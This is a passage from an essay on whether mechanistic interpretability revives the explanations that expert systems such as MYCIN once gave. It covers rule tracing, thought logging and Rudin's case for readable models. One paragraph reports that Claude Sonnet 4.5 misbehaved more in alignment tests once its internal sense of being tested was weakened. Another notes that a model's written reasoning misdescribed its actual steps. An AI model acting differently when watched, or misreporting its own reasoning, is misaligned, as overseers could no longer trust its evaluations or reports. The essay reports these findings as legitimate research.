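The problem is with the last premise. Two questions can serve the same purpose and still be different, because it also matters what would count as an answer. A physician in 1700 and a physician today would both want to know why a patient had a fever and how to treat it. But the earlier one might have asked which bodily fluid was out of balance, and no laboratory result could have answered that.

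### Retrieving an explanation or discovering one

On that score, there is a good case that the question is new:

1. An expert system explained its advice by retrieving what people had put into it.
2. Nobody puts the mechanisms into a trained network, so researchers have to discover them.
3. A retrieved rule is the one the program ran, whereas a discovered mechanism is a hypothesis that needs evidence.
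4. Expert systems explained themselves to their users, whereas mechanistic interpretability mainly informs researchers.
5. Inquiries that differ in all these ways ask different questions.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) support the second premise in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that networks learn their abilities rather than being designed with them, so even developers mostly don't understand the mechanisms. Kästner and Crook (2024) conclude in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study a complex network the way biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into simpler functions, looking for the part that performs each one, and testing their account by experiment.

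Chris Olah and colleagues' main example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers and sorted the neurons into families. They then followed the connections backward from the curve detectors, through line detectors, to simple edge detectors. To check whether the curve detectors responded only to particular curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves, and the detectors responded whatever the colour or filling. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of the original, and it responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit had about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences could describe what it did.

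The hand-built copy is good evidence that the account could produce the behaviour, although a different account might also pass the test. A user of MYCIN who doubted one of its rules never needed such evidence and could start arguing about medicine straight away. The biggest change is that someone who doubts a network first has to establish what it is doing.

The contrast between retrieval and discovery is not sharp, however. MYCIN could retrieve a rule but not the strategy implicit in the order of its conditions, which Clancey's group had to work out. Nobody wrote ID3's chess trees by hand, yet a program could trace every decision they made. Explanations of networks are therefore uncertain because the networks store knowledge in terms nobody had agreed on, not just because they learned it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make discovery look more like retrieval by arguing that trained networks contain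 implicit explanations for researchers to extract.

The audience has indeed shifted from users toward researchers. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between explainability, which serves ordinary people such as doctors and patients, and interpretability, which serves theorists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also describes the field as producing insights for researchers and developers rather than for the public. But expert systems never served only their users. MYCIN's first explanation command displayed LISP for programmers, and TEIRESIAS was for specialists. Ordinary people also benefit indirectly from research they can't follow. Kästner and Crook note that people's trust in a technology often depends on believing that someone understands it deeply.

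Even if these differences were complete, they wouldn't necessarily change the question. A driver with a manual can look up why a warning light is on, while a mechanic without one has to take things apart and test a guess. Their methods and grounds for confidence differ, but both want to know why the light is on.

### Steps and reasons

The case for a divided question begins with an ambiguity:

1. Someone who asks why a machine gave an answer may want the steps that produced it or the reasons for accepting it.
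2. Rule bases recorded the steps but mostly left out the reasons.
3. Researchers can now recover some of the steps in neural networks.
4. Knowing the steps does not supply the reasons.

It follows that researchers are recovering an answer to the question about steps, while the question about reasons had hardly any answer to lose.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 shows that a good reason to accept an answer can be very different from the steps that produced it. The model's written explanation gave a good reason to accept 95 but misdescribed the steps. The opposite could have happened in the pneumonia case. A perfect description of the network's steps might have shown that it treated asthma as protective, which would have been a terrible reason to send a patient home.

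MYCIN contained few justifications for its rules, as Clancey found, but people wrote the rules, so a doctor who doubted one could at least find someone to ask. A neural network learns its weights in training, so there is no such person to ask about a weight. Part of what was lost was therefore having someone responsible for the reasoning, and finding a circuit doesn't restore that.

With that qualification, the divided view fits the evidence best. But it leaves out the considerations the system relied on, good or bad, which fall between the steps and the justification.

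### Reading a system's beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to read these considerations directly, as propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as belief or desire, toward a statement that can be true or false. A list of active concepts isn't enough to identify one. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the statement isn't enough either, because a lending system might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group as a belief or as a goal.

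Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. The paper's example is a chess program, but a log for the lumbar puncture case might look like this:

```
Judgement (1.0):  the patient has a fever and a stiff neck
Judgement (0.8):  the patient has meningitis
Goal:             confirm the diagnosis
Goal:             order a lumbar puncture
```

Reason logging, an extended version of thought logging, would also record which attitudes led to others. The result would look much like MYCIN's history tree, which recorded goals, conclusions and the rules that connected them. But MYCIN built its tree as it ran, whereas a thought logger would have to infer every entry from the numbers inside a neural network.

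The proposal develops a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers can know almost everything about a network's computation. They still lack a theory that connects computation to beliefs. Chalmers draws two main clues from existing theories: what a state carries information about, and how the system uses it.

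Current methods detect parts of this. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when they gave it a sentence about a tower in Rome to complete, it did not name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit changed less than a change in a person's belief would. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers could read the colour of the piece on each square. When they changed a colour inside the network, it chose moves that suited the altered board. A third group recovered statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" by using separate probes to detect names and countries and to match them.

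These methods mostly find statements researchers already had in mind, and reveal little about goals. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected concepts, but don't generally combine them into statements. Written reasoning comes in complete statements and may include goals, but it can be false or leave out what mattered.

One objection is that machines don't have beliefs. Chalmers answers with a broader notion that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Chalmers also denies that a system needs a separate internal sentence for each belief. That protects the general idea from the argument by Ramsey and colleagues, but reason logging is more vulnerable to it. Its links require that one belief led to a conclusion while another played no part, and Ramsey and colleagues thought a network might never allow that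 distinction.

A perfect log would also leave the question of justification open, because an accurately recorded reason can still be a bad one.

### Too large to describe

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers can get even the steps of a large model into a usable form. The argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) comes down to four premises:

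1. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes.
2. People can work only with a short account, ideally one that fits in short-term memory.
3. Such a short account has to leave out rare cases.
4. Rare cases are often where the danger lies.

Shrinking a terabyte to a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, is a reduction of a billion to one. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They also think the field's record is poor. In one of their examples, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

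The third and fourth premises are convincing. A short description of the GPT-2 feature for web addresses would miss the exception for "twitter", and a short decision tree might not mention asthma. The second premise sets a higher standard than anyone applied to expert systems. MYCIN's rules didn't fit into a paragraph or anyone's short-term memory, and a doctor looked up the few that mattered to the case. Kästner and Crook argue similarly that patterns recur in networks and that a fairly abstract description is often enough.

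However, looking things up was safer in MYCIN, because the program could list every rule that bore on a conclusion and the doctor knew that nothing else was relevant. A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that fully answering even one question about a network requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Showing this seems to be the real difficulty, and it would remain even if every neuron had a clear label.

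One response is to settle for a partial understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. They describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had no complete account of the model, but they could still discover that the original result was misleading.

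That is a useful result, and it counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict that the returns have been roughly nonexistent. But it also supports part of their case. They recommend working with patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual mechanisms, and adjusting a representation in this way is close to that. The DeepMind team says its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Williams and colleagues reply that the field was never committed to studying only the smallest parts. Biologists describe mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules, and a description at any of these levels can be mechanistic.

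Gao still wants full understanding, because engineers who don't know why a safety measure works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao cites a 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour that used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In the weight-sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Those models were designed to be easier to explain, so the comparison favours the method, as Gao partly acknowledges. Gao also accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but defends the attempt because success would be very valuable.

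### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem in decisions where mistakes can ruin lives. The argument in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is roughly this:

1. An explanation of an opaque model is a second model, which must sometimes disagree with the first. Otherwise people could use the explanation and discard the original.
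2. In high-stakes decisions, a wrong explanation can do serious harm.
3. A readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. In those cases, people should use the readable model.

COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, predicts whether a defendant will commit further offences. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list of rules, which a program derived from examples, was about as accurate:

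```
IF aged 18–20 and male, THEN predict arrest within two years.
ELSE IF aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences, THEN predict arrest.
ELSE IF more than three prior offences, THEN predict arrest.
ELSE predict no arrest.
```

A defendant can check this by hand, and a lawyer can object to the use of sex as a factor. Long questionnaires are also easy to fill in wrongly. If each of 130 entries independently had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one.

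Rudin's first premise applies well to rule extraction, where one model imitates another, but less well to a circuit. An account of how a network detects curves isn't meant to replace the network, so it can be incomplete without being false. But Rudin is right that imitation can mislead even when the outputs match. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped predict them. Rudin points out that this didn't show that COMPAS used race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which COMPAS might have used instead.

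The third premise holds best for data whose inputs already mean something to people, and the pneumonia results support it. In 2018, Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, but nobody has since built a readable model that can hold a conversation like a current language model. The argument remains strong for credit scores and parole decisions. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring companies to report how well readable models perform.

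COMPAS also shows that secrecy can make an old-fashioned system as closed to inspection as a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if its owner published the details.

### What each kind of account allows

| Kind of inspection | Rule base | Extracted rules | Circuits | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored knowledge | Yes, but hard in large collections | Yes, though the rules may omit the network's errors | In part: many neurons and features have readable descriptions | No: it concerns one answer |
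| Tracing one decision | Yes, exactly | The rules' steps may differ from the network's | For some prompts, with gaps | Easy to follow, but may omit what mattered |
| Checking the whole | For small groups of rules | The rules can be compared, but may not match the network | No general method | No |
| Repairing a part | Yes, but harder as the system grows | Only if the rules replace the network | Sometimes, with possible side effects | Editing the text may change one answer, but not the model |
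| Asking for a justification | Rarely stored, but people could ask the author | No | No | Often available and open to checking, but perhaps not what produced the answer |

A language model's written reasoning can justify advice better than MYCIN's rules did. MYCIN could not explain why it withheld tetracycline from young children, whereas a language model can write that the drug stains growing teeth, and a doctor can check this in a textbook. But the rule MYCIN gave was certainly the one it had applied, while a doctor may not know whether a language model's reason, even an excellent one, had any effect on its advice.

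### Was there a Kuhn loss?

In the chemical example of a Kuhn loss, chemists gave up the old explanation of why metals resemble one another, and for a time they also stopped expecting a theory to answer that question.

The question about machines never disappeared so completely. Researchers worked on extracting rules from networks throughout the 1990s, and the pneumonia project's team refused to use a network they couldn't inspect. But the standards for success changed. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes deep learning as a period when the field put understanding cognition on hold and pursued results that were easier to measure. Both accounts can be true, because the people who wanted explanations often weren't the ones building the most capable networks.

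People lost a working answer to the question, but only for some kinds of inspection. They could read MYCIN's rules, trace its decisions and repair it, but couldn't do these things nearly as well with the networks that followed. They lost much less of their ability to justify a system's reasoning, since the rules had mostly lacked justifications, or to check a whole system, since that had worked only on a small scale.

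The comparison with chemistry fails in one respect, because the older and newer chemists were trying to explain the same metals, whereas a rule trace explained MYCIN and a circuit explains a different machine. Nor did anyone show that production rules were false, as chemists concluded about phlogiston. Developers turned to networks because rules were expensive to write and couldn't do many of the things people wanted. A hospital or a court can therefore still get the old kind of explanation wherever a readable model is good enough. But no expert system could converse on almost any subject, as language models can, so there was no earlier explanation of that ability to lose. A full account of how a language model works would be the first.
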